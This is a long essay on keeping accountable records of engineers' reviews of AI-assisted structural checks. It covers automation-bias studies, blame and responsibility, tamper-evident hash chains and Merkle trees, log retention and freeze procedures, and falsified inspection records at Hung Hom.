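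Studies of engineers are rarer, and one found nearly the opposite problem. In *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) asked 90 people, mostly engineering students, to choose the better of two jet engine brackets with advice from a simulated AI. Where one bracket was clearly better, the AI was right 71% of the time, but in the first experiment the typical participant followed it only 57% of the time. When the brackets were about equally good, participants in that experiment followed an arbitrary suggestion 78% of the time. The effect disappeared in a second experiment that added manufacturing time as a third criterion. Showing an example to explain the suggestion made no detectable difference.

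These participants may have resisted bad advice because the weight and stiffness of both brackets were on the screen beside the advice, whereas Marsh would have had to open another file. In the 2025 experiment *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked values that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports against the original tables, much as an engineer checks a slab depth against a drawing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they were less likely to correct a wrong value when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. An approval screen should therefore show the current drawing beside the assistant's figure, and rejecting a result should take no more clicks than accepting it.

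Professionals doing their own work are probably less likely to follow wrong AI advice than volunteers in an online test. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias in studies where experts did realistic tasks. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public.

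Even the lower rate would be a problem in the invented tower, where ten column checks used the superseded drawing. If a reviewer accepted each wrong result with a probability of 8.3%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one getting through would be

1 − (1 − 0.083)¹⁰ ≈ 58%

The cadets' task was very different, so this is only an illustration of how a small rate adds up.

### Forming a view first

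One proposed remedy is to have people do their own analysis before they see the AI's. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues for this in hazard analysis, the work of listing what could go wrong with a system. An engineer who starts from an AI's list tends to think in its categories and to spend more effort verifying it than looking for what it missed. The engineer may also doubt any hazard the AI left out, and managers who see a draft within minutes may allow less time for the rest of the work.

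Siddique treats these four effects as multiplying. As an illustration, if each effect left the engineer with 80% of their remaining ability, all four together would leave 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The argument is theoretical, and its figure of 60 to 70% for the share of reviewers' effort spent on verification is an estimate rather than a measurement. If the argument is right, testing the AI tool alone is not enough, because the same tool can help or harm depending on the order of work.

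The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first, but wrong advice still led them to abandon 38 correct ones. Because the researchers had saved the first estimates, they could count how often the advice helped and how often it hurt, which a firm cannot do if it saves only the final answer.

In the invented slab example, Marsh could have entered the effective depth from the current drawing before the software revealed the assistant's result. The software would then have compared the two values, 260 mm and 360 mm, and stopped the approval because they differed.

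### Do written reasons improve checking?

Many firms would respond to these findings by making reviewers write down their reasons. There is little evidence that this improves the checking itself, and most of it is indirect, because researchers have usually tested accountability (the expectation of having to justify one's performance) rather than written reasons for accepting AI output.

In an early paper, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) presented accountability as a remedy for automation bias. In another experiment, reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

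Results with professionals were less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly test scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Imposing accountability on the pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Making someone feel accountable is much harder than imposing accountability through a form.

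The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock offered an explanation for such mixed results in a 1999 review. They concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will face questions from a well-informed audience that cares how they reached it. People who learn that they must justify a decision only after making it tend to defend it.

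A "reasons for accepting" box that appears after the engineer has clicked "approve" probably improves the paperwork more than the checking, though honest reasons may still help an investigator. A question about a specific action is more likely to improve the checking, because an engineer who knows they will have to record which revision they opened has a reason to open one. Nobody seems to have tested this on engineers reviewing AI output.

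A large firm could run the test itself. It would give the form to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers, plant known errors in the work both groups review, and have the software remove those errors before release. If reviewers without the form caught 60% of the planted errors, the firm would need roughly 80 planted errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 80%.

Reviewers should also fill in the form during the review. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions afterwards often reported remembering instrument readings that had never appeared. An engineer interviewed after a collapse could sincerely believe they had opened a drawing when they hadn't, so the event log should record which files the reviewer opened.

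### The moral crumple zone

A record that names only the reviewer also affects who gets blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the people who oversee automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

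One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room made it appear shut, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts nevertheless attribute the accident to operator error.

The person closest to an accident may also deserve some of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's oversight of its drivers and its lack of measures against complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Without evidence of those decisions, the driver's inattention would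 have seemed to explain the whole accident.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. Neither the maker nor the user of a machine that learns can fully do this, so he worried that it may cause harm for which nobody is fairly to blame, while Elish is concerned that someone gets blamed anyway.

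Matthias has several critics. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that the ordinary ways people hold each other responsible are flexible enough to prevent a responsibility gap. Peter Königs (2022) questions whether such gaps would matter as much as people assume. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) accept that gaps exist but describe several kinds, some of which come from organisations and laws as well as from learning machines.

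The invented slab is a poor example of Matthias's gap. Anyone who thought about it could have predicted that an assistant with access to two revisions would sometimes pick the wrong one, even though nobody could have predicted that it would pick revision B on 9 March. Whoever gave it that access can therefore answer for the choice, provided the record identifies them.

### Being fair to the reviewer

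Whether a reviewer is judged fairly depends on what they could reasonably have done, so the firm should record their working conditions. Recording these once for each batch of work takes far less time than repeating them for every decision. The entries below are invented.

| Condition | What to record | Invented entry for 10 March |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | When the work arrived and when it was due | 30 column checks arrived at 14:00, due at 17:00 |
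| Workload | Other duties in the same period | Answering questions from the site |
| Competence | Relevant experience, and training on this tool | Chartered engineer; no training on how the assistant selects files |
| Information available | A copy of the approval screen, and what lay behind it | Result and calculation on screen; file names only in the full reply |
| Authority to refuse | Whether the reviewer could reject or delay the work alone | Could reject a result; needed the project manager's consent to miss the deadline |
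| Decision to deploy | Who approved the tool for this task, and on what evidence | Engineering director, after a trial on 50 columns, none with two drawing revisions in the folder |

Marsh had an average of six minutes for each column, less any time spent on questions from the site. A hand calculation could take most of that time, but comparing the depth with the current drawing would take only a minute or two. Marsh therefore had time for the depth comparison, which was the check that mattered, but chose a different check, perhaps because nobody had explained how the assistant selected its files. The director had approved the tool after a trial that could not have revealed this error.

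The time allowed for review needs particular attention, because managers may expect AI to shorten reviews when it can lengthen them. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta in which software reviewers took longer when they could see AI-suggested code changes, because they felt obliged to vet them. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the suggestions on the reviewers' screens. That was reasonable because the code's author still saw them, but it would be dangerous to hide the assistant's work from the only engineer reviewing a slab.

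If the firm does not allow the extra time, reviewers may stop looking closely. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance, and that this is as much a rational response to the workplace as a psychological tendency.

Competence can also decline. The Institution of Civil Engineers warns that an engineer who has never checked a retaining wall by hand will struggle to spot a subtle error in an AI-generated design. A professional title does not show whether someone has that experience, so the record should include when the reviewer last did this kind of calculation without AI.

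Where possible, these facts should come from a source other than the reviewer, who has an interest in showing that the workload was impossible, just as a manager has in showing that it was light. The approval software can supply the queue and the deadline. Whoever decided to deploy the tool should sign that entry personally.

### Whom workers blame

A September 2026 survey suggests that workers often place blame higher in the organization than the employee closest to the problem. TRADESAFE, an American supplier of safety equipment, polled 514 US workers in construction, manufacturing, logistics and similar fields. Each saw a flawed safety procedure with one of three randomly assigned origins: a human author, a reviewed AI draft, or an unreviewed AI draft.

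Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) gives the results for the scenario in which the mistake led to a serious injury:

| Version of the procedure | Blamed company leadership or the safety department |
|---|---|
| AI draft, no review | 56% |
| Written by a person | 49% |
| AI draft, reviewed | 39% |

For the unreviewed draft, only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. This does not necessarily contradict Elish, because that employee had not reviewed anything. When someone had reviewed the draft, the share blaming leadership or the safety department was 17 percentage points lower. The published figures do not show who was blamed instead. If it was the reviewer, the result would be close to what Elish describes.

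If the three groups were about the same size, a 17-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, while the 7-point gap between the unreviewed draft and the human one easily could be. The survey measures opinion about a hypothetical injury, and courts may judge differently.

The respondents also disagreed about whether review happens. Among company leaders, 74% said someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents before use, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. Some of the leaders may be mistaken, or the groups may mean different things by "review". Recording what the reviewer did on a form would help show which explanation is right.

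EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports that 67% of frontline workers would trust a safety policy less if they learned that AI had helped to write it. That gives firms a motive to leave AI out of the record. Having a qualified person review the document is a better option, since 78% of respondents said that such a review increases their trust. Only 18% said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in such documents.

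### Disagreements, overrides and refusals

The record should have separate entries for disagreements, overrides and refusals to sign, because they have different consequences. Someone who disagrees may have no power over the decision. An override sets aside a result, whether it came from the AI system, a warning or a colleague. A reviewer can refuse to sign without knowing the right answer.

A record of a disagreement needs the objector's own words, the evidence they had and a reply from a named person. The minutes of the Miami bridge meeting show why the other side should not write the summary. The person whose decision is challenged should not be able to close the entry alone. Unfinished thoughts are worth recording too, because engineers may drop a concern when the AI system has not raised it, as Siddique suggests.

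The record of an override needs to include both results and the reason for preferring one. The override also needs its own check, since people sometimes wrongly reject good advice. In the first of the bracket experiments by Nandy and colleagues, the typical participant picked the worse design 27% of the time even though the AI had suggested the better one. A firm that treats every override as a sign of healthy scepticism will miss these mistakes.

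An engineer's refusal to sign must stay in the record even if someone else signs later. Otherwise, a manager under pressure could take the work to a second engineer, and the record would show only the approval. The second engineer should see the refusal before signing and state what has changed since. The firm should also record any consequence for the person who refused, such as removal from the project, because people don't really have the authority to refuse if they are punished for using it.

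Suppose Marsh had refused to approve the invented slab check and had written, "I cannot confirm that the 360 mm depth comes from the current drawing. I will sign when someone has checked it." A technician would have opened revision C, found a depth of 260 mm and sent the column back for shear reinforcement. The record would then contain a failed check, a refusal and a late drawing, and would look worse than the one with Marsh's approval.

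## Keeping records intact and available

An accurate record can embarrass the firm that keeps it, as a refusal to sign would have done in the invented example, so someone may later want to change it. Firms also lose records by accident, because software deletes old files on a schedule that nobody has matched to the life of the building. A firm needs a way to detect changes and a plan for keeping the record readable for decades.

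### How a hash chain exposes an edit

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into a 32-byte hash. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

Storing a hash beside each entry gives little protection, because someone who edits the entry can replace its hash as well. A hash chain ties the entries together by feeding each hash into the next:

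*h*(*i*) = *H*(entry(*i*) and *h*(*i* − 1))

The table shows a chain of three entries about the invented slab, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. Suppose that after the slab fails, someone changes the second entry from "did not open the drawing" to "compared the depth with the current drawing".

| Invented entry | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI run, 9 March: effective depth 360 mm, from revision B | a41f | a41f |
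| 2. Review, 10 March: repeated the arithmetic, did not open the drawing | 7c09 | e2b6 |
| 3. Approval, 10 March, 16:20: no shear reinforcement | 5d83 | 19fa |

The second entry no longer matches its stored hash, 7c09. If the editor replaces that hash with e2b6, the third stored hash stops matching, although nobody has changed the third entry.

However, an insider who controls the whole log can recompute every hash from the edit onwards. The log then contains e2b6 and 19fa, and all the hashes match. The insider could also delete the approval and leave a shorter chain that is just as consistent. Nobody could detect either change from the chain alone.

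The remedy is to give the latest hash to someone outside the firm. If the client received 5d83 on the evening of 10 March, neither the rewritten chain nor the shortened one will contain it. The hash protects only the entries made up to that evening, so a firm that sends one every Friday leaves up to a week of entries unprotected.

In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records with hashes to date documents. Their company, Surety, later printed a hash in the *New York Times* every week. To change an earlier record undetected, a forger would have had to alter every library's copy of the newspaper.

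In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey showed how to protect a log on a computer that an attacker might later take over. The computer starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. It seals each entry with the current key, hashes that key to get the next one, and destroys the old one. An attacker who breaks in finds only the current key and cannot work backwards to earlier keys, so cannot forge earlier entries. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can derive all the others and check every seal.

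Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that an attacker controls whatever the computer writes after the break-in, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent it. Preventing deletion requires something physical, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

Their design also depends on the computer being trustworthy when it wrote the entry. An engineering firm can't always assume this, because the people with a motive to change the record may run the log from the first day. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, therefore treat whoever runs the log as untrusted and rely on outside auditors who keep demanding proof that it hasn't been altered. Tampering goes undetected if nobody checks the log, so a client who files the Friday hashes and never compares them with anything gains little from receiving them.

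### Signatures and timestamps

A digital signature links an entry to the signer's key, which a hash does not do. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature on the slab approval would show that someone with access to J. Marsh's private key signed that exact file, but not that Marsh had read it.

A signature is also weak evidence of when someone signed, since the date usually comes from the signer's own computer. A trusted timestamp provides stronger evidence. The firm sends the file's hash to an independent service, which adds the time and signs both. The service does not receive the file itself. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued a standard format for trusted timestamps in 2001.

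A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time, but the file may be older. If the firm's rules require a timestamp at sign-off, this prevents anyone from writing an engineering check after a collapse and passing it off as earlier work.

Both methods become less secure over time. In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey suggested SHA-1 as a hash function, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A tower may stand for 50 years, so its owner will have to renew the protection by using a newer method to timestamp the files together with their old timestamps. The owner has to do this while the old method is still sound, because a new timestamp can't restore trust in records that could already have been forged.

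### Proving one entry among a million

To check one entry in a simple chain against a lodged hash, a reader also needs every entry after it. Crosby and Wallach calculate that proving a single event in a log of 80 million this way might take 800 MB of data. Their method needs 3 KB. It uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains.

Suppose the invented slab log has a fourth entry, the release of the reinforcement drawing, and that *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the hashes of the four entries:

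left = *H*(*a* and *b*)

right = *H*(*c* and *d*)

root = *H*(left and right)

The firm gives the root to the client. To prove later that the approval was the third entry, the firm sends the client the approval, *d* and "left". The client hashes the approval to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get "right", and combines "left" with "right". If the result matches the root the client already holds, the approval was in the log and nobody has changed it.

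The proof took two extra hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A million is just under 2²⁰, so proving one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The client has also checked the approval without seeing the other three entries, which matters if the log includes work for other clients. The software should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, so that the client cannot work out short entries by guessing.

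A Merkle tree can also be used to prove that today's log contains the whole of an earlier log, unchanged. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives an example in which a log grows from four entries to seven. A reader who kept the old root needs only one more hash to confirm that the first four entries are intact. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

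Certificate Transparency is the best-known use of these trees. Browsers use certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, so an authority that issues one to the wrong person can put users at risk. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs, where website owners can look for any they never requested. Laurie and colleagues describe their tree as essentially the one Crosby and Wallach proposed, and say the method would work for any kind of data.

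Their version dates from 2021, and the IETF classes it as experimental. In June 2026 the IETF published a standard with a wider scope, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which covers signed statements about goods or software in any supply chain. Such a log could in principle include a statement that a steel beam passed its test, or that a calculation used revision C.

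A dishonest firm can also keep two logs and show one to the client and the other to the insurer. Each log is internally consistent, and each recipient's proofs work. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem unsolved and advise treating the operator of each log as a trusted third party. The recipients can catch the firm by comparing the roots they received. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) describes another defence, in which organisations that distrust each other link their histories. If the contractor adds the engineering firm's latest hash to its own log every week, the firm cannot rewrite its earlier records without the contractor's help.

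A small firm can get most of the benefit from a simple chain and a weekly email to the client. Even the full system is fast enough. The prototype that Crosby and Wallach built in 2009 handled 1,750 events a second, so it would have processed the invented firm's 440,000 yearly interactions in about four minutes.

### False entries and missing ones

None of these methods ensures that an entry is accurate. They would preserve a false statement by Marsh unchanged, and might make it more convincing, because a reader could mistake proof that nobody changed the entry for proof that it was accurate.

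They also cannot supply an entry that nobody made. At Renton, nobody created a record of the door plug's removal, so there was no entry for a chain to protect.

False alarms are more common than either. Resaving a spreadsheet can change its hash even if every number stays the same, and so can moving it to a system that rewrites document properties. A mismatch shows only that the file is different, so someone still has to find out how. Firms should therefore store the original file untouched and let people work on copies.

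### Two hours of cockpit audio

Routine deletion can destroy evidence that nobody wanted to hide. The cockpit voice recorder on flight 1282 was designed to keep only the latest two hours of sound. The audio the NTSB recovered begins at 18:31, about 80 minutes after the door plug blew out and more than an hour after the aircraft landed.

The recorder ran for as long as the aircraft had power. Under the airline's manual, pilots were supposed to pull its circuit breaker, if possible, as soon as the aircraft was secure. They didn't, and maintenance staff arrived too late. Someone would have had to cut the power about 80 minutes earlier to save the sound of the blowout. The separate flight data recorder kept data for longer, and its 68 hours of measurements survived.

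The captain and a flight attendant tried several times to speak over the interphone and failed. Because the audio was missing, investigators could not tell whether the noise alone explained this or whether better equipment or training would help.

The NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that were hampered because a cockpit voice recorder had overwritten its audio. Ten of them concerned runway incursions, where an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when they shouldn't be. A severe crash usually cuts power to the recorder, which preserves the audio. After a near miss, the aircraft often keeps flying and its recorder overwrites the evidence, as happened on both aircraft after a close call in Austin, Texas, in February 2023. An engineering firm faces the same risk when someone catches an error in time, because nothing forces anyone to stop and save the files.

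Instructions alone had not solved the problem, because pilots who have just landed a damaged aircraft are preoccupied. The NTSB asked in 2002 for airlines to add switching off the recorder to their checklists, and the FAA advised them to do so the following year. Alaska Airlines has since made dispatchers, flight operations staff and maintenance controllers responsible for it as well as pilots.

The US also moved to longer recordings in 2024, when Congress required cockpit voice recorders to keep 25 hours of audio on new airliners from 16 May 2025 and on existing ones by 16 May 2030. The requirement applies to smaller new aircraft from 2027 and 2029, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*. Europe has required 25 hours on large new aircraft since 2021.

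The change costs little in a new aircraft. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) estimates that choosing the longer recorder adds at most about $5,200. Replacing the recorder in an existing aircraft requires a new unit, which costs around $25,000 even at the lower end of the market. But even a 25-hour recorder can overwrite an event before anyone saves the recording. In some of the NTSB cases, investigators heard about the event late, and an aircraft that flies all day would record over it by the following evening or soon after.

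### What AI suppliers keep

An AI supplier also keeps its logs only briefly, because they serve its own purposes, such as detecting misuse. In mid-2025, according to the companies' documentation, OpenAI and Anthropic generally deleted requests that businesses sent through their APIs within 30 days, and Google deleted those sent through its Gemini API within 55 days. There were exceptions, such as content flagged as misuse, and some customers could arrange for the supplier to store nothing. Suppliers often revise these terms, so a firm has to check its current contract.

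| Evidence or structure | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Cockpit audio on flight 1282 | 2 hours |
| Cockpit audio on a new US airliner | 25 hours |
| Boeing's factory video at Renton | 30 days |
| Business requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, mid-2025 | Usually up to 30 days |
| Business requests to Google's Gemini, mid-2025 | 55 days |
| An airliner | Often 20 to 30 years |
| An ordinary building, by the Eurocodes' guideline | 50 years |

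In the invented example, the assistant checked the slab on 9 March. A supplier with a 30-day retention limit would have deleted its copy by 8 April, perhaps before the contractor poured the concrete. If the slab failed five years after people moved in, the supplier would have no copy to give an investigator.

Chats in an ordinary account usually last longer, because the supplier keeps them until the user deletes them. But the record depends on one engineer's account, which the firm may close when they leave. Legal minimum retention periods do not solve the problem either, since they are mostly much shorter than the life of a building or do not apply to design tools.

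### Export at sign-off, freeze after an incident

A firm that uses an outside supplier should export the record when someone signs off the decision, while every part of it still exists. The approval software can do this automatically by copying the prompt, the reply, the retrieved files and the review form to storage the firm controls, reopening the copy to check that it works, and sending the latest hash to the client. If the export fails, the software should withhold approval, because it may be impossible to repeat the export a few weeks later.

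The second step is a freeze, an order to stop deleting anything that might bear on an incident. For the invented firm, the procedure could be:

1. The firm names one person who must order the freeze, and a deputy. Any engineer, site manager or client can ask for one, and the named person must record the reason for any refusal.
2. A collapse or a crack triggers a freeze. So does an approved check that turns out to be wrong, or a supplier's notice of a fault in the model.
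3. Within an hour, IT staff suspend automatic deletion in the event log, email, messaging, door access and video systems.
4. They copy the files before anyone opens them, and record the hashes of the copies. Nobody tidies the project folder or deletes the superseded drawing.
5. The same day, the named person writes to the AI supplier and the contractor, giving the accounts, dates and model version, and asks them to keep what they have.
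6. Only someone who had no part in the decision can lift the freeze, and must do so in writing.

Naming one person avoids the confusion at Grenfell, where everyone thought someone else was responsible. Letting others ask for a freeze helps when the named person is busy, absent or personally involved.

The fourth step matters because removing revision B from the folder would destroy the evidence of what the assistant could see. A conscientious engineer who discovers the mistake would want to remove that revision at once to protect the other columns, but it is better to copy the folder first and then block the assistant's access to the old revision.

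A freeze can preserve only records that still exist. Boeing's video had been gone for about 11 weeks when the door plug blew out, so even an immediate freeze order would not have recovered it. Defects in buildings often take years to appear, so exporting records at sign-off is much more important than freezing them later.

The firm can rehearse finding an exported record and stopping deletions. Someone picks an approved check from last year, announces a hypothetical crack, and times how long both tasks take. If a system deletes its data after 30 days and the firm would normally take six weeks to hear of a problem on site, the deletion period is too short.

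### Who may read the record

People will soon put very little in a record that everyone can read, but someone must be able to read it for it to be useful. Schneier and Kelsey's compromise gives each entry a type and its own encryption key, and the trusted machine gives each reader keys only for the types they may see. The chain runs over the encrypted entries, so a reader can confirm that the whole log is intact while reading only part of it. In the invented firm, the client might read inputs and results, while only an investigator could read how long Marsh spent on each column.

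That second kind of entry is personal data. UK data protection law forbids a firm to keep personal data longer than its purpose requires, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody can alter. The firm can encrypt the personal details separately and destroy the key when they are no longer needed, which leaves the chain intact. Alternatively, Crosby and Wallach's tree lets the operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

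Lawyers will also ask about privilege, the right to withhold certain legal communications from a court. In English law it covers confidential advice between lawyer and client, and documents made mainly for litigation that is under way or reasonably expected. A slab check from March is neither, and sending a copy to a lawyer after the collapse does not change that. Even a report written after an accident may not qualify. In 1979, in *Waugh v British Railways Board*, the House of Lords ordered the railway to disclose its internal report on a collision that had killed an employee. The report was meant equally for the lawyers and for improving safety, so litigation was not its dominant purpose. A firm that wants legal advice after a failure should keep that advice in a separate file and assume that it will have to disclose the original record.

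Safety recordings have more protection in aviation, though less than pilots would like. When the FAA proposed the 25-hour recorder, 37 of the 114 submissions raised privacy concerns. Pilots' unions and individual commenters feared leaks, discipline, prosecution and lawsuits, and some expected crews to censor themselves, which could cause accidents. A longer recording would also expose earlier flights unrelated to the event.

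The FAA replied that its rules already bar it from using the recordings to impose civil penalties or act against a pilot's licence. But it conceded that it cannot control what an airline does with a recorder once the airline has it back. The unions' objection therefore still applies to the employer. Marsh faces the same problem, because the firm could use review times in an appraisal even if a regulator promised not to use them in enforcement.

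A firm can promise, in the employment contract or an agreement with staff, to limit how it uses review times, though the promise doesn't bind a court. It might allow access only to investigate an error or set workloads, and bar managers from using the times to rank engineers. The software should also log every search of the records so that staff can find out if someone breaks the rule.

### When the firm or the software is gone

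By the time a tower is 50 years old, the firm that designed it may well have closed. If the firm encrypted its records and did not pass on the keys, nobody can read them. A more common way to lose records is to stop paying for storage, because the storage company will eventually delete the account. The client should therefore hold its own copy of the building's records, with the keys, from the day of sign-off. When the building is sold, the new owner should open a sample of the files before the seller's access ends, since a complete list of files does not show that any of them can be opened.

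Records can also gradually become unreadable as their file formats go out of date. An analysis model from 2026 may need a program that no computer can run in 2050. Firms can reduce this risk by saving each item in both its original format and an open one. The original lets someone rerun the calculation for as long as the program still works, and the open copy should stay readable afterwards. PDF/A, a version of PDF designed for archives, suits drawings and reports, IFC suits building models, and plain text suits logs and lists of input values.

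The original and the converted copy will have different hashes. The log should record the conversion in a separate entry naming the program and the person who ran it, or a later reader may mistake the converted copy for a forgery. Conversion can also lose information. A PDF of the invented slab calculation would show 0.63 MPa but might drop the formulas behind it, so someone has to compare the two copies while software can still open both.

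### Keeping everything, or less

Storage cost is a poor reason to delete interaction records. The hypothetical firm produces 88 GB of interactions a year, so 50 years of records would take up 4.4 TB, which fits on a single hard disk. The serious objections to keeping the records concern people and lawsuits.

An opponent in a lawsuit may obtain any message a firm has stored. An engineer's careless joke about a column could sound damning in court. Some lawyers therefore advise firms to delete whatever they aren't obliged to keep. Deleting records on a routine schedule is generally lawful before any dispute is expected, but it becomes dangerous once a firm expects a claim. English court rules require lawyers to tell their clients to preserve documents as soon as litigation is contemplated, including those a routine schedule would delete. A judge may assume that whatever a firm destroyed after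 that point would have hurt its case.

A court can also override a supplier's deletion schedule. In May 2025 a US judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September. An engineering firm that relied on OpenAI to delete its prompts would have had them kept for a lawsuit that didn't involve it.

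The firm has strong reasons to keep the engineering content of safety-critical decisions for the life of the building. The inputs, replies, checks and sign-offs contain little personal data beyond names, and future owners may need them to protect residents. The firm can delete the logs of trivial work, such as budget estimates, after a few years.

Records of working conditions are the hardest to set a retention period for. The entries for 10 March include Marsh's workload, interruptions and deadline, which are more sensitive than anything in the calculation. Privacy is a reason to delete them early, but they are also Marsh's best defence. Without them, an investigator five years later would see only that Marsh failed to open a drawing. Restricting access to these entries is therefore better than deleting them. The firm could keep them encrypted for as long as a claim against Marsh is possible,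 and give Marsh a copy.

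## How records are gamed and how to test them

Hashes and backups preserve whatever people wrote, including false entries. Gaming a record means making it look better than the work behind it. Some people do this to deceive and others because they are busy and type whatever the form accepts, but both kinds of entry mislead investigators.

### Inspection forms at Hung Hom

In 2018, reports spread in Hong Kong that workers extending Hung Hom railway station had cut the threads off steel reinforcing bars to hide poor connections. The government appointed a commission of inquiry. *Final Report of Commission of Inquiry into the Construction Works* (Hartmann and Hansford, 2020) concluded that workers had cut no more than 2% to 3% of the threaded bars and that the cutting did not threaten the structure. But it also found serious failures in the inspection records.

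The railway company MTR Corporation managed the project, and Leighton was the main contractor. Staff from both firms had to inspect the work together when the steel was in place, and again just before workers poured the concrete, because the concrete would hide the steel. Both firms signed a form for each inspection. For the tunnels and train sidings beside the station, MTR could produce only 715 of the 1,479 forms required (48%).

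| Area | Forms found: steel inspection | Forms found: inspection before pouring |
|---|---|---|
| North approach tunnels | 21 of 64 (33%) | 13 of 59 (22%) |
| South approach tunnels | 23 of 42 (55%) | 27 of 44 (61%) |
| Train sidings | 287 of 659 (44%) | 344 of 611 (56%) |

One Leighton engineer testified that he needed a three-colour photocopier to print the forms and that mistakes were hard to correct. Engineers began to arrange inspections by WhatsApp or phone and promised to send the form later. Many never sent it, and others sent large batches long afterwards, which MTR's staff had to complete from sketchy notes and photographs. Hartmann and Hansford blamed poor management, which had allowed "a form of contempt for the process" to develop, and did not accept that people had been too busy.

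MTR made things worse when it tried to fill a similar gap in the records of the station itself. In 2018 it had to reassure the government about the couplers, threaded sleeves that join steel bars end to end. It lacked proper records from the time of the work, so staff compiled a spreadsheet from photographs and other indirect evidence. The spreadsheet apparently became a set of signed checklists, backdated to February 2017, which recorded that workers had installed the couplers correctly. But a design change had removed many of the couplers, so the checklists included parts that did not exist.

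MTR's checklists carried a note at the foot marking them as retrospective. Leighton prepared similar checklists without such a note. A late entry can be honest and useful if it gives the date of the work, the date of writing, and what the writer relied on.

Because records were missing, MTR also could not show how well workers had fitted the couplers that replaced another type of joint in the tunnels and sidings, so its engineers assumed a 35% loss of strength. On that assumption, about 150 metres of wall in the sidings needed strengthening. Three of the four independent engineers who advised the commission thought the walls were already safe.

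### Calculations copied from another firm

An engineer can also fill a gap in the record with work done for a different building. CROSS UK report 1298 describes calculations for a rooftop extension that were meant to show that damage to one part of the building would not bring down much more of it. Another engineer obtained the PDF, changed the font, replaced the original firm's name on each page and submitted the calculations for a different project. That engineer had not properly considered what the second building required.

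A building control officer caught the fraud. The copier had missed one place where the original firm's name appeared as an image. Suing would have cost the firm £40,000 to £50,000, with no guarantee of recovering the money, so the firm chose instead to protect its PDFs before sending them out. That makes copying harder, but someone can still retype a calculation.

Reasons are even easier to copy than calculations. In the invented tower, J. Marsh could paste "depth confirmed against the current drawing" into the records of all 30 columns due that afternoon. Software can flag identical wording, but a match is weak evidence of gaming, because an engineer who used the same method on 30 columns would have the same reasons for each.

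### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated, and the government published his findings in 2009 as *The Nimrod Review*.

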